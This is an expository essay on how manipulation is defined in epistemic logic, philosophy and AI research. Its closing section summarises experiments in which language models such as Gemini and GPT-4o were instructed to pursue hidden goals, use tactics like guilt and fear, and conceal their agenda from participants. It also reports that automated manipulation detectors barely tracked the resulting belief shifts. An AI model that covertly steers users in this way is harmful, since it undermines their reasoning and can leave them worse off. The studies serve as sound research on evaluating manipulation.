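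Most researchers restrict the lists so that an agent is aware of a formula exactly when he is aware of every basic proposition in it. Schipper concedes that this is a substantial assumption, because people can have several thoughts and fail to connect them. The restriction is a serious problem for modelling manipulation. The only basic proposition in the formula EᵈᵢEⱼq is "the customer buys this model", and the customer is certainly aware of that, so he would automatically be aware that she might be deliberately getting him to buy. A modeller must therefore either drop the restriction or treat her intention as a basic proposition of its own, like the c of the first two-world model.

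*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) extends the approach with a more expressive logic into which Fagin and Halpern's can be translated.

### Why worlds alone are not enough

Economists usually work with events, which are sets of states (their name for possible worlds), rather than lists of formulas. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) prove that this approach rules out unawareness.

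One of their examples shows what goes wrong. If a man breaks into a house, the dog barks, and if a dog gets in, the cat howls. Sherlock Holmes infers from a silent night that nobody came. Watson misses the significance of the silence, as a customer might miss the absence of repair records, and still thinks that a man, a dog or nobody might have come. He then doesn't know that there was a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it. This looks like unawareness, but it happens only when nobody came, so in this model "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody came" are the same event. Watson knows that he doesn't know that nobody came, so he is aware of that event. He is therefore aware of being unaware of a human intruder.

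The general result needs four conditions. U(E) is the set of states at which the agent is unaware of the event E, K(E) is the set of states at which he knows E, and Ω is the set of all states.

- Plausibility: if he is unaware of E, he doesn't know E and doesn't know that he doesn't know it. U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- KU introspection: he never knows that he is unaware of E. K(U(E)) = ∅.
- AU introspection: if he is unaware of E, he is unaware of being unaware of it. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
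- Necessitation: he always knows what is true in every state. K(Ω) = Ω.

Then U(E) is empty for every event E, so the agent is never unaware of anything. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that the agent is unaware of E at some state. By AU introspection, he is also unaware of U(E).
2. By plausibility, applied to U(E), he doesn't know that he doesn't know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, he doesn't know U(E) at any state. "He doesn't know U(E)" is therefore true everywhere, which makes it the event Ω.
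4. So he doesn't know Ω, which contradicts necessitation.

One can replace necessitation with monotonicity, the condition that whoever knows an event also knows whatever it implies. Then an agent who is unaware of even one event knows nothing. Knowledge in KBE satisfies both conditions, so adding an unawareness operator defined on its sets of worlds would not help.

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, objects that necessitation is false of an agent who is unaware of something, so it can't be used against the standard model. He proposes a revised model that allows unawareness. Dekel and colleagues had already considered dropping both necessitation and monotonicity, and they give a small example in which unawareness is then possible. But they add a weaker requirement, that an agent who is aware of something knows the obvious truths about it, such as that it is either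 so or not so. With this requirement, an agent who is unaware of one thing is again unaware of everything.

The weaker requirement is so powerful because every obvious truth is the same event, Ω. A customer who knows that either it is raining or it isn't therefore also knows that either she is steering him or she isn't. Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions. The first is that an agent who knows a statement also knows every other statement that is true in the same states, and likewise for awareness. Fagin and Halpern's lists violate this assumption, because a list can include one such statement and omit another. The second is that every statement is either true or false in every state, including the states that exist only in the agent's mind.

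### States with a smaller vocabulary

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, give up the second assumption. They use several spaces of states, some with a richer vocabulary than others. Two spaces are enough for the unsuspecting customer:

- The upper space has four states, which specify whether he buys (q) and whether she intends him to (c).
- The lower space has two states, which specify only whether he buys.

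A projection links each upper state to the lower state left after deleting c. Suppose the actual state is the upper one in which q and c are both true, but the only state the customer considers possible is the lower one in which q is true. He knows that he is buying. He knows neither c nor its negation, because c has no truth value in that lower state. The statement "he doesn't know c" also contains c, so it has a truth value only in the upper space, and he doesn't know that statement either. The same is true of "he doesn't know that he doesn't know c" and every further statement in the series.

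The proof of the impossibility theorem now fails at its last step. "He doesn't know that he is unaware of c" is true throughout the upper space, but the model now contains other spaces as well. He can therefore fail to know this statement and still know whatever is true in all states of all spaces.

The saleswoman considers only the actual upper state possible, and the customer is unaware of c in that state, so she knows that he is unaware of it. To represent this for several agents, Heifetz and colleagues let each agent's possible states lie in a different space. In their main example, the owner of a firm knows that a lawsuit may reduce its value, and a potential buyer knows that an innovation may increase it, but neither has thought of the other's possibility. In Schipper's version, the shares are worth $100, and each event would change their value by $20. At a price of $100, the owner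 thinks he is selling something worth $100 or $80, and the buyer thinks she is getting something worth $100 or $120. Each knows what the other has overlooked, and both want to trade. Standard theorems rule out such speculative trade when the traders' rationality is common knowledge, but they assume that everyone is aware of everything.

Schipper reports that Halpern and Rêgo proved that these structures can describe exactly the same situations as Fagin and Halpern's if awareness depends only on basic propositions and knowledge has its usual strong properties. Heifetz and colleagues' model therefore has the same problem as that restriction. Anyone in the model who is aware of an event is also aware that somebody else may know it, so the model can't represent a customer who has thought about repair records but hasn't considered whether the saleswoman has read them.

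### A definition of manipulation by unawareness

One can combine KBE's deliberate effects with Fagin and Halpern's unrestricted lists. The following definition is a construction from these parts, and none of the researchers named here proposes it. Influencer i manipulates target j by unawareness, with regard to φ, if and only if:

EᵈᵢEⱼφ ∧ Eᵈᵢ¬AⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ

The influencer deliberately brings it about that the target's actions lead to φ, and deliberately brings it about that the target is unaware of this. Leturc and Bonnet's formula can be true in a world where nobody deliberately influences anyone. Keeping the two conditions separate prevents this. The table compares the two definitions, assuming that the saleswoman has deliberately kept each customer in the state described.

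| Customer in case D | Is he aware of m? | Manipulation in KBE, hidden from knowledge | Manipulation in KBE, hidden from belief | Manipulation by unawareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trusting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unsuspecting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The original Case D therefore doesn't satisfy the new definition, because its customer is the trusting one. But she has clearly manipulated him, so unawareness can't replace ignorance in a definition of concealment. Unawareness is better treated as one way of being ignorant. If concealment means deliberately preventing explicit knowledge, it covers all three customers, and the modeller can then ask whether each customer lacks the evidence or has never had the idea.

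The answer affects what the saleswoman has to do. She might tell a wary customer that she has no stake in his choice. Saying this to an unsuspecting customer would give him the idea that she might have a stake, so she does better to keep talking about running costs.

It can be hard to tell whether such silence is deliberate. As with the other forms in KBE, it counts as concealment only if she has noticed that he is unaware of her interest and has deliberately avoided making him aware of it.

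### What a warning changes

Suppose a friend tells the unsuspecting customer that the shop's staff work on commission. The customer doesn't believe it and buys the machine as planned. In Fagin and Halpern's terms, the warning has added formulas to his list but hasn't ruled out any world he considers possible. Schipper reviews logics of changing awareness, including one by van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada in which formulas can be added to an agent's list or removed from it.

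The disbelieved warning has turned an unsuspecting customer into a trusting one. By the definition above, he is no longer a victim of manipulation by unawareness, though he buys the same machine just as confidently and remains a victim in KBE's sense. But he is now aware of a possibility that later evidence can support. Suppose he gives the friend's story a probability of 5%. If he then notices that she has left out the repair records, the likelihoods used earlier for such an omission raise this to about 21%. Before the warning, he had no such probability to raise. Evidence would also fail to persuade a customer who was so sure of her that he gave the story a probability of exactly zero, because under Bayes's rule a probability of zero stays at zero.

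The same effect makes unawareness difficult to observe. Schipper remarks that showing the buyer in the lawsuit example a diagram of the model would presumably make her aware of the lawsuit. Similarly, asking a customer whether he thought the saleswoman was on commission makes him aware of the possibility, and a "no" could come from a customer who had considered it and trusted her or from one who had never considered it.

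After a vaguer warning, a customer may believe that shops use tricks he has never heard of without being able to name one. KU introspection allows this, because it rules out only knowing which particular thing one is unaware of. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) allows a different language at each world, so it can model agents who are unsure whether they are aware of everything. The warned customer might take a friend along or wait a day before buying, though he couldn't say what he was guarding against.

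### Games in which a player has overlooked something

In an ordinary game, all the players have the same tree of possible moves in mind. A game with unawareness has a forest of trees, one for each level of awareness. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) explains that a player at a point in one tree may perceive the situation as a point in a less expressive tree. In the more expressive tree for case D, the saleswoman chooses whether to show the repair records. The less expressive tree leaves out that choice, so a customer who has it in mind sees only her advice about running costs.

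The customer can infer something from the seller's silence only in the richer tree, where the customer knows that repair records exist. When customers know this, sellers with the best records show them. The remaining sellers then look worse on average, so the best of those show theirs too, and so on until customers take silence to mean the worst record. Economists call this unravelling, and it can't start with a customer who has never thought of repairs.

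Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested whether sellers exploit buyers' unawareness by keeping quiet. In their experiment, a seller knew the quality of a product and could disclose verifiable information before a buyer decided how many units to purchase. Quality had two dimensions. Some buyers were uncertain about both, while others were uncertain about the first and unaware of the second. The theory predicts unravelling only for buyers who are aware of both dimensions, and the results were consistent with this. But the outcome arose because some sellers naively mentioned the second dimension and their buyers became confused, so the experiment is only weak evidence that sellers exploit unawareness. It also suggests that making someone aware of a possibility doesn't ensure that they will reason well about it.

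A more sophisticated buyer would also ask why the seller brought the matter up. Schipper argues that the method for solving such games should include this question. The usual solution, an equilibrium, assumes that players know one another's strategies, often from experience, but players cannot have learned about a move they have never thought of. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper instead use forward induction, in which a player who sees an unexpected move looks for a rational purpose behind it before dismissing it as a mistake. A customer who hears for the first time that some washing machines flood kitchens would then consider both the danger and what the saleswoman gains by mentioning it.

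*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies when an informed party gains by mentioning something new. A principal offers contracts to an agent whose costs she doesn't know, and she is unaware of some of the cost levels he might have. If she has overlooked higher costs, an agent whose costs she has already considered may gain by telling her about them, because he looks better by comparison, though this can fail when there are more than three cost types. If she has overlooked only lower costs, no type of agent tells her. Similarly, a saleswoman has reason to mention an unreliable third machine that her customer has never heard of, and to say nothing about a better one sold across the road.

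## Cases that a test of concealment gets wrong

The saleswoman is hiding her interest from the wary, trusting and unsuspecting customers alike, although they differ in what they have thought of. Some manipulators hide nothing. A teenager who wants a new phone can ask for it at every meal until her father gives in. He knows what she wants and how she is trying to get it, yet people commonly call this kind of nagging manipulative. A test of concealment can miss such open manipulation, and it can also condemn harmless secrets, as when friends plan a surprise party.

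### The case for hidden influence

In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Goodin tests for manipulation by asking whether the interference is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the putative will of the people subject to it. In 1981, Alan Ware described manipulation as influence whose workings the target does not know or understand.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum gave an especially influential version of the view in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). They define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand the decision. Their examples in *Online Manipulation* (2019) include advertisements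 aimed at vulnerable teenagers and psychological profiling in elections. The view is still current in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user.

The best argument for the view is that a target who sees the influence can take it into account. A customer who knows about the saleswoman's commission can discount her advice, ask for the repair records or try another shop. If he still buys, he has allowed for her interest and made up his own mind.

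Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, but gives a second argument for it. If a manipulator acts openly and the target goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence, and if the target goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. There seems to be no room for open manipulation between these two cases, whereas hidden influence is easy to tell apart from both. Carroll and colleagues reason similarly that influence the target is aware of amounts to persuasion if the target assents and coercion if not.

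### Pressure in plain view

Klenk quotes an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty. It does, and she cancels. Barnhill points out that a guilt trip can be obvious. Klenk adds that Janice may know exactly why Mike is putting on this show, and that she would probably react the same way even if he admitted it.

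Recognising the influence doesn't help Janice as it helps the customer, because her guilt need not fade when she knows who caused it. Flattery likewise kept working on shoppers who had recognised it. Janice's case also fits neither half of the dilemma. Mike didn't coerce her, since she could still have gone, but she may well object to how he worked on her feelings, and she would have no reason to object if he had only persuaded her.

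Moti Gorin describes a case in which two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival openly wants her to relapse. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises the pleasures of being drunk. She relapses after a stressful event, her work suffers, and he gets the promotion.

In a case by Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville, a trick works on people who all know it is one. Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promise to treat black American defectors well. The black soldiers know that the promise is false and is meant to sow distrust. But the white soldiers may not know that the black soldiers know this, and even a white soldier without prejudice may suspect that some of his comrades are racist. American soldiers will fight only if it is common knowledge that nobody will defect. The promise destroys that common knowledge,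 and the army withdraws the black units. The soldiers lack knowledge of one another's beliefs, so a test that covers only what each of them knows about the propagandists detects no concealment.

Leturc and Bonnet's formula for manipulation requires that the influencer deliberately gets the target to act and deliberately keeps the target from knowing this. Neither Mike nor the nagging teenager satisfies it. The teenager does satisfy their formula for coercion, which covers any open instrumentalisation, so KBE puts her in the same category as an armed robber.

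### The salesman who gets caught

Klenk also gives an argument that does not depend on intuitions about guilt trips. A car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by asking the buyer to imagine what his coworkers would think. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation succeeds only if the target stays unaware. If the buyer realizes what the salesman is doing, their view implies that no manipulation took place.

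Klenk objects that a test of concealment makes whether the salesman manipulates depend on how alert his customer is, when it should depend on what the salesman does. The test would also suggest that victims are partly to blame for not noticing, and it would encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators.

This argument is weaker than the examples. Many words for influence imply success. For example, a liar hasn't deceived a listener who doesn't believe the lie, though the liar may deserve just as much blame for trying. A defender of the hidden-influence view can likewise call the salesman's remark manipulative while denying that it manipulated anyone. Klenk has some sympathy for this distinction but thinks the view is about manipulative acts.

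A defender could instead define manipulation as an attempt at hidden influence, although Susser and colleagues reject that option. A formal version would need an operator for intention, which KBE lacks. Mike still wouldn't count as a manipulator under either change, because he isn't trying to hide anything.

### Hiding the aim or hiding the method

Some philosophers have tried to save the view by being more precise about what manipulators hide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Radim Belohrad thinks manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, while Gregory Whitfield requires only that their methods obscure their intentions and make them deniable. These accounts fit case D, the hidden commission, but not nagging, or teenagers who press a friend to smoke. The aims in those cases are obvious, and it is not clear that the tactics work, or count as manipulation,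 only if the aims are deniable.

A more promising reply is that the method has to stay hidden, even if the goal does not. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) favour a definition of subliminal techniques that lists three things a person may not notice: the attempt at influence, how it works, and its effects on decisions, values and beliefs. Janice knows that Mike wants her to stay at home, but she may not notice that his repetition has made New York seem more dangerous than it is.

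One of Klenk's examples is hard to explain with this reply. Zaire works in online marketing and is an expert on targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how they reached her and that somebody hopes to profit from them. She tries to ignore them, but she begins to wonder whether she should have children after all.

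A defender could say that Zaire still doesn't know how far the advertisements are responsible for her doubts, but hardly anyone knows that about any influence. The customer in case A (the declared interest) can't say how much of his decision he owes to the figures and how much to the saleswoman's pleasant manner, yet her explanation isn't manipulative for that reason. If concealment means only that the method is unknown, Zaire remains a counterexample. Broadening it to include any unnoticed effect would leave the view unable to separate manipulation from persuasion.

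KBE cannot be used to test this reply, because it has no variable for how a message influences the target's choice, such as by changing his beliefs or making him feel guilty, and does not record what he believes about that influence.

### Harmless secrets

Suppose Ruth is planning a surprise party for her friend Daniel. She gets her brother to invite him to the flat for a drink, as though it were the brother's own idea. Ruth deliberately gets Daniel to come, he comes deliberately, and she makes sure he doesn't know she is behind it. The KBE formula is therefore true, even in its strong form, but few people would say she has manipulated him.

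Leturc and Bonnet could answer that Ruth isn't using Daniel, since she acts for his sake. Their formula doesn't represent whose end an action serves, but adding this would not settle whether she is using him. Massimo Renzo, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, argues that someone who manipulates you for your own good has made your happiness his own end and is imposing that end on you.

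The party is less of a problem for Susser and colleagues. As Klenk notes, defenders of the hidden-influence view claim only that manipulation must be hidden, so they can accept that some hidden influence is not manipulation. His example is a nurse who assists at your operation without your noticing. Susser and colleagues also require the influencer to exploit a weakness in how the target decides. But it is hard to say whether Daniel's trust in an ordinary invitation is a weakness, and the saleswoman in case D relies on much the same trust.

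Goodin's second question gives a clearer answer if one applies it to the interference as well as to its result. Daniel would presumably not mind the secrecy once he knew what it was for. The customer in case D gets a machine that suits him, but he would mind having taken advice from someone who only posed as neutral. To include this condition, a model would need to represent the target's hypothetical preference about whether to object to the influence if he knew all about it. This preference can differ from person to person, so Ruth's plan is harder to excuse if she knows that Daniel hates surprises.

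One could also accept that Ruth manipulates Daniel but deny that this is a criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Cohen counts many harmless influences as manipulation, such as calming somebody's insecurities to make a conversation easier, and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He also thinks no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. In his view, cases resemble clear examples to a greater or lesser degree, and lack of transparency is only one of the relevant features. His view easily accommodates the party case, but people who call an act manipulative usually mean to criticise it.

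### Inducing a mistake

In 1996 Robert Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Case D fits this description well, because the saleswoman gives her customer a false belief about herself and keeps his attention away from repairs.

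Whether an influence counts as manipulation can depend on who decides what the ideals require. Noggle's 1996 account uses the influencer's own standards, an approach that Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards as the most significant of the recent attempts to clarify the concept. In Barnhill's example, Mike thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. Her guilt is not a fault by his standards, so on this account he is not manipulating her.

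Other philosophers use an objective standard, and Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. Her definition requires that the target fall short in ways that are typically not in the target's interest, or likely not in the present context. Ruth would not count as a manipulator under this definition, but she would without that condition, because she has deliberately given Daniel a false belief about why he is going to the flat.

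*Interpersonal Manipulation* accepts that the 1996 account avoids the counterexamples to hidden influence, but still rejects it. Nagging is one difficulty, since a father who gives in to it may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. Noggle's most recent version, the Mistake Account of 2025, is meant to cover such cases. It defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, and pressure induces akrasia, or choosing against one's own better judgement. A father who thinks his daughter should not have a phone but gives in to her nagging and buys one has made the second kind of mistake.

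It is doubtful that manipulative pressure always works through akrasia. Cohen has objected to this claim, and Noggle's own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether it will convince people. The father might sensibly decide that a quiet week is worth the price of a phone. On this view, he then makes no mistake, so his daughter has not manipulated him, even though she nagged him in the same way.

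A formal version would need a standard of correctness for each of the target's attitudes. This is easy for beliefs, because a model already specifies which propositions are true. The formal version would also have to allow a gap between what the target judges best and what he does. If his preferences express his better judgement, a purchase he makes against that judgement is an irrational choice, so neither Lorini and Sartor's definition of influence nor Bonnet and colleagues' counts it as something the influencer got him to do.

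Renzo's account is similar, but he describes the fault as a failure to respond adequately to reasons. The manipulator deliberately interferes with the target's efforts to respond to them, and the target either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. Case D fits the second possibility well, since one-sided advice leads the customer to a suitable machine.

### Indifference to the target's reasons

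Klenk shifts attention to how the influencer chooses a method. On his account, an influencer acts manipulatively if and only if:

1. the influencer aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by a certain method; and
2. the influencer disregards whether that method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator may care whether the target has good reasons. A parent who disguises vegetables as dinosaurs may care a great deal that the vegetables are healthy, but does not care whether the disguise shows the child the reason to eat them.

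The definition can cover both open and hidden manipulation because it does not depend on what the target knows. Klenk says that Mike's case and the other open cases all satisfy it. But Mike's case is less clear, because Janice might reasonably consider his parental fear. He is manipulating her only if he would have said the same thing whether or not it drew her attention to a reason.

The account has more trouble with honest persuasion. Suppose the saleswoman in case A shows her customer the complete figures only because she has noticed that they sell more machines, and would have sung him a jingle if that had worked as well. She is indifferent to whether her method reveals his reasons, so on this account she is manipulating a customer who has all the facts he needs. Ruth is also a manipulator on this account, because she chose an invitation that conceals the real reason for coming.

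Klenk accepts that his definition covers many commercial dealings. He treats manipulation as a morally neutral category that may include coercion. This position is consistent, but it leaves open which cases people should object to, which is what most people want to know when they ask whether someone has manipulated them.

A model of Klenk's account needs a variable for what the target learns about his reasons from a message. A modeller could then adapt Ward and colleagues' test of intention by supposing that the customer is certain to buy if the saleswoman sends her message, but learns nothing from it about his reasons. If she would still send it, she is indifferent in Klenk's sense.

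### Definitions written for AI systems

Even between people, it is unclear how much intention is needed for manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. It seems plausible that Joan is manipulating them into feeling guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to. KBE cannot represent her as doing this deliberately, because its agents always know what they are deliberately bringing about. Marcia Baron thinks that aiming to get someone to do what one wants, while being reckless about the means, is enough intention for manipulation.

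Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, do not require intent at all. Their definition is for language agents, machine learning systems that act only by producing text. Such an agent's communication is manipulative if a person registers something from the agent and responds in a way that benefits it, for at least one of these reasons:

- the influence has bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
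- the person has adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person is under pressure, because the agent will impose a cost for not doing what it says.

This definition requires that the system benefit from the person's response, whereas other definitions require intent. Designers often know a system's objective function, so they can check whether the response increases its reward. Kenton and colleagues expect this condition to separate manipulation that the objective encourages from error.

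But an accident can also be profitable. Suppose we stretch the definition to cover a shop, and the customer in case E, the empty shelf, wrongly concludes that the last machine must be the popular one. He buys it because of this belief, and the saleswoman earns a commission. If the shelf counts as something he registers from her, all the conditions hold, even though she never thought about him.

Kenton and colleagues admit that the definition may be too broad. It covers graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, stories that play on emotions, jokes and plot twists. For safety, they would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it benefits people. The definition also counts threats as manipulation, because they are a form of pressure.

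Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) objects to definitions that list alternatives in this way, because they don't explain what the alternatives have in common. Designers who follow such definitions can also face conflicting requirements, as when making a system more transparent makes it harder to prevent harm.

Carroll and colleagues keep intent as a criterion for manipulation but define it by behaviour. The table lists their four axes and what each would require in a formal model.

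| Axis | What it means for an AI system | What a formal model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing a person's behaviour increases the system's reward in training | The system's utility, and how it depends on the target |
| Intent | The system acts as if it were planning how its behaviour affects some objective | A test of intention, such as Ward and colleagues' |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of the specific ways in which the system is trying to change them | The target's beliefs about the influence |
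| Harm | The person ends up worse off | The value of outcomes to the target, and a baseline for comparison |

Their proposed definition counts a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Leaving out harm is right for case D, which may do none. But the definition wrongly excludes Mike's guilt trip, which is intentional but not covert, and wrongly includes Ruth's party, which is both intentional and covert.

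Later work has questioned covertness and intent in particular. Franklin and colleagues applied the axes to the European Parliament's June 2023 amendments to the AI Act. They expect more covert influence to be more manipulative on average, but they treat covertness only as a proxy because guilt trips can be manipulative without being covert. They also want the law to cover changes in people's preferences, since these may not affect behaviour until much later.

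Cardiff University gives an example of influence without the usual intent. A company can have software test two versions of a web page on visitors and automatically adopt the one that sells more. The winning version may exploit visitors' weaknesses, although the designer only wanted a good page. Carroll and colleagues' behavioural notion of intent might still apply, but only if one can regard the selection process as a kind of planning.

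The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its 2026 revision, describes several ways to deal with such systems, without favoring any of them. One could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and deny that software manipulates. One could also say that software manipulates in a looser sense, or look for carelessness in the way the system works or in its designer.

The last table compares the accounts with a rough version of common judgement, which is an assumption about ordinary usage, not a survey result. Bold type marks disagreement. The table assumes that the customer in case D would object to the saleswoman's pose and that Daniel would not object to Ruth's secrecy.

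| Account | Argument or favour (A, B) | Threat (C) | Hidden commission (D) | Mike's guilt trip | Nagging | Surprise party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common judgement | No | No, coercion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leturc and Bonnet | No | No | Yes | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |
| Goodin | No | No | Yes | **No** | **No** | No |
| Susser and colleagues | No | No | Yes | **No** | **No** | Only if his trust is a weakness |
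| Noggle, 1996 | No | No | Yes | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |
| Noggle, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Only if it induces a mistake | Only if the father acts against his better judgement | **Yes** |
| Klenk | Only if she is indifferent to revealing reasons | Possibly | Yes | Yes, according to Klenk | Yes, if the teenager is indifferent to revealing reasons | **Yes** |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | **Yes** | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes**, if it benefits Ruth |
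| Carroll and colleagues | No | No | Yes | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |

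## How studies of AI systems draw the line

If manipulation requires concealment, researchers have to find out what the target knew about the influencer to measure it. Most experiments on AI systems record something easier to observe, such as whether people changed their minds after talking to a chatbot, or whether its messages contained guilt trips and scare stories.

### Minds changed and tactics counted

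The largest recent study, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tests the company's model Gemini 3 Pro. It defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Following Noggle, it describes the result as a faulty mental state. The process by which manipulation in this sense works is always harmful, because it undermines people's ability to decide for themselves, and the outcome may also leave them worse off. The study therefore measures process and outcome separately.

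The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then rated it again. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- Explicit steering. The model had a covert goal, and its instructions told it to use particular manipulative tactics.
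- Non-explicit steering. The model had a covert goal but no instructions about tactics, apart from an order not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- Cards. Participants turned over cards with one-sided arguments and did not talk to an AI.

Each experiment also tested whether people would act on their opinions. After discussing a policy, they could sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then could ask to see an adviser and stake bonus money on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements, then could ask to consult an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial. Participants learned afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements were invented.

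The table compares each chatbot condition with the cards. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of the outcome were twice as high with the chatbot. "Strengthened" means people who were neutral or already leaned the chatbot's way moved at least half the remaining distance towards full agreement. "Switched" means people who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. Bold type marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

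| Outcome | Policy, explicit | Policy, non-explicit | Finance, explicit | Finance, non-explicit | Health, explicit | Health, non-explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | **1.46** | **1.39** | **4.76** | **3.53** | 1.04 | **0.73** |
| Switched | **2.10** | **1.83** | **3.44** | **3.05** | **1.42** | 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | **1.34** | **1.25** | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
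| Committed money | 1.25 | 1.25 | **1.52** | **1.38** | 1.16 | 1.02 |

The effects were largest in finance. Among people who had preferred the other fund, 35% switched after reading the cards, compared with 65% under explicit steering and 62% under non-explicit steering. In health, the chatbot without instructions about tactics strengthened opinions less often than the cards did. The researchers suggest that the health cards were unusually convincing because they were presented as reviews from a focus group, and that safety training may have made the model dull on health topics. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

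To measure the process, the researchers looked for eight tactics in the model's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning a group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They used another language model to check replies from the policy experiments only, and it found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their opinions about policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less opinion change, while maligning a group and casting doubt on other sources were correlated with more, though the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

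The count is uncertain. The judging model agreed with expert labels on about 95% of clear examples, but it matched human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones.

Neither measure separates manipulation from other persuasion. The researchers call their measure of changed opinions "persuasive efficacy" because people may have been responding to ordinary arguments as well as to manipulative tactics. The count of tactics is based only on the text, so it would include Mike's guilt trip, although he hides nothing from his daughter. It would also give the saleswoman in case D (the hidden commission) a score of zero as long as she makes only true statements about running costs. A test of concealment would classify the saleswoman's conduct as manipulation, but not Mike's.

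The experiments also cannot show the effect of concealment, because the chatbot's goal was hidden in both conditions. To measure that effect, the researchers would need another chatbot that used the same arguments but stated its goal at the start, as the saleswoman does in case A.

Participants rated, on a five-point scale, whether the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves, which comes close to a judgement of its motives. Under non-explicit steering, the average was 3.80 in finance, 3.64 in policy and 2.73 in health. Participants therefore tended to think the chatbot was trying to help them in finance and policy, the two areas where it influenced them most, although it had been instructed which side to argue for. Trust in its motives may have made the chatbot more effective. But a dull, repetitive chatbot could also be both less convincing and less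 well liked, and averages can't show whether the people who doubted its motives were the ones who resisted it.

### Stated and hidden intent

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, make the influencer's hidden goal part of the design. Their taxonomy, PUPPET, first separates manipulation from other influence by how far the influence is hidden, whether it exploits vulnerabilities, and whether it is tailored to the individual. Not every feature has to be present. An influence is hidden when the stated intent, such as to help or inform, differs from the real one, such as to sell something or keep the user talking. Whether the manipulation is wrong is a separate question that depends partly on whether it benefits the user, so a surprise party can count as manipulation without being wrong.

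In one experiment, 1,035 people from the US and the UK asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o for everyday advice over five to ten exchanges. A participant might first rate the claim that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial, and then ask the model whether to start investing. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or prosocial, and instructions not to let the user realise it had an agenda. In the other two, it gave balanced advice. The model also received a profile of the participant in half the conditions of each type.

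Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points out of 100, counting shifts in either direction. That average includes the conditions with balanced advice, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief are a better indication, and they were about twice as high when the model had a harmful incentive. A smaller replication with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 participants produced an average shift of 15.8 points.

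Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods for automatically detecting manipulation, deception or unethical persuasion to the conversations. The scores were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. A detector of mental manipulation, for example, had a correlation of −0.02 with the size of the shift. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly, at 0.14. Language models that read the conversation and predicted the participant's final belief did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46.

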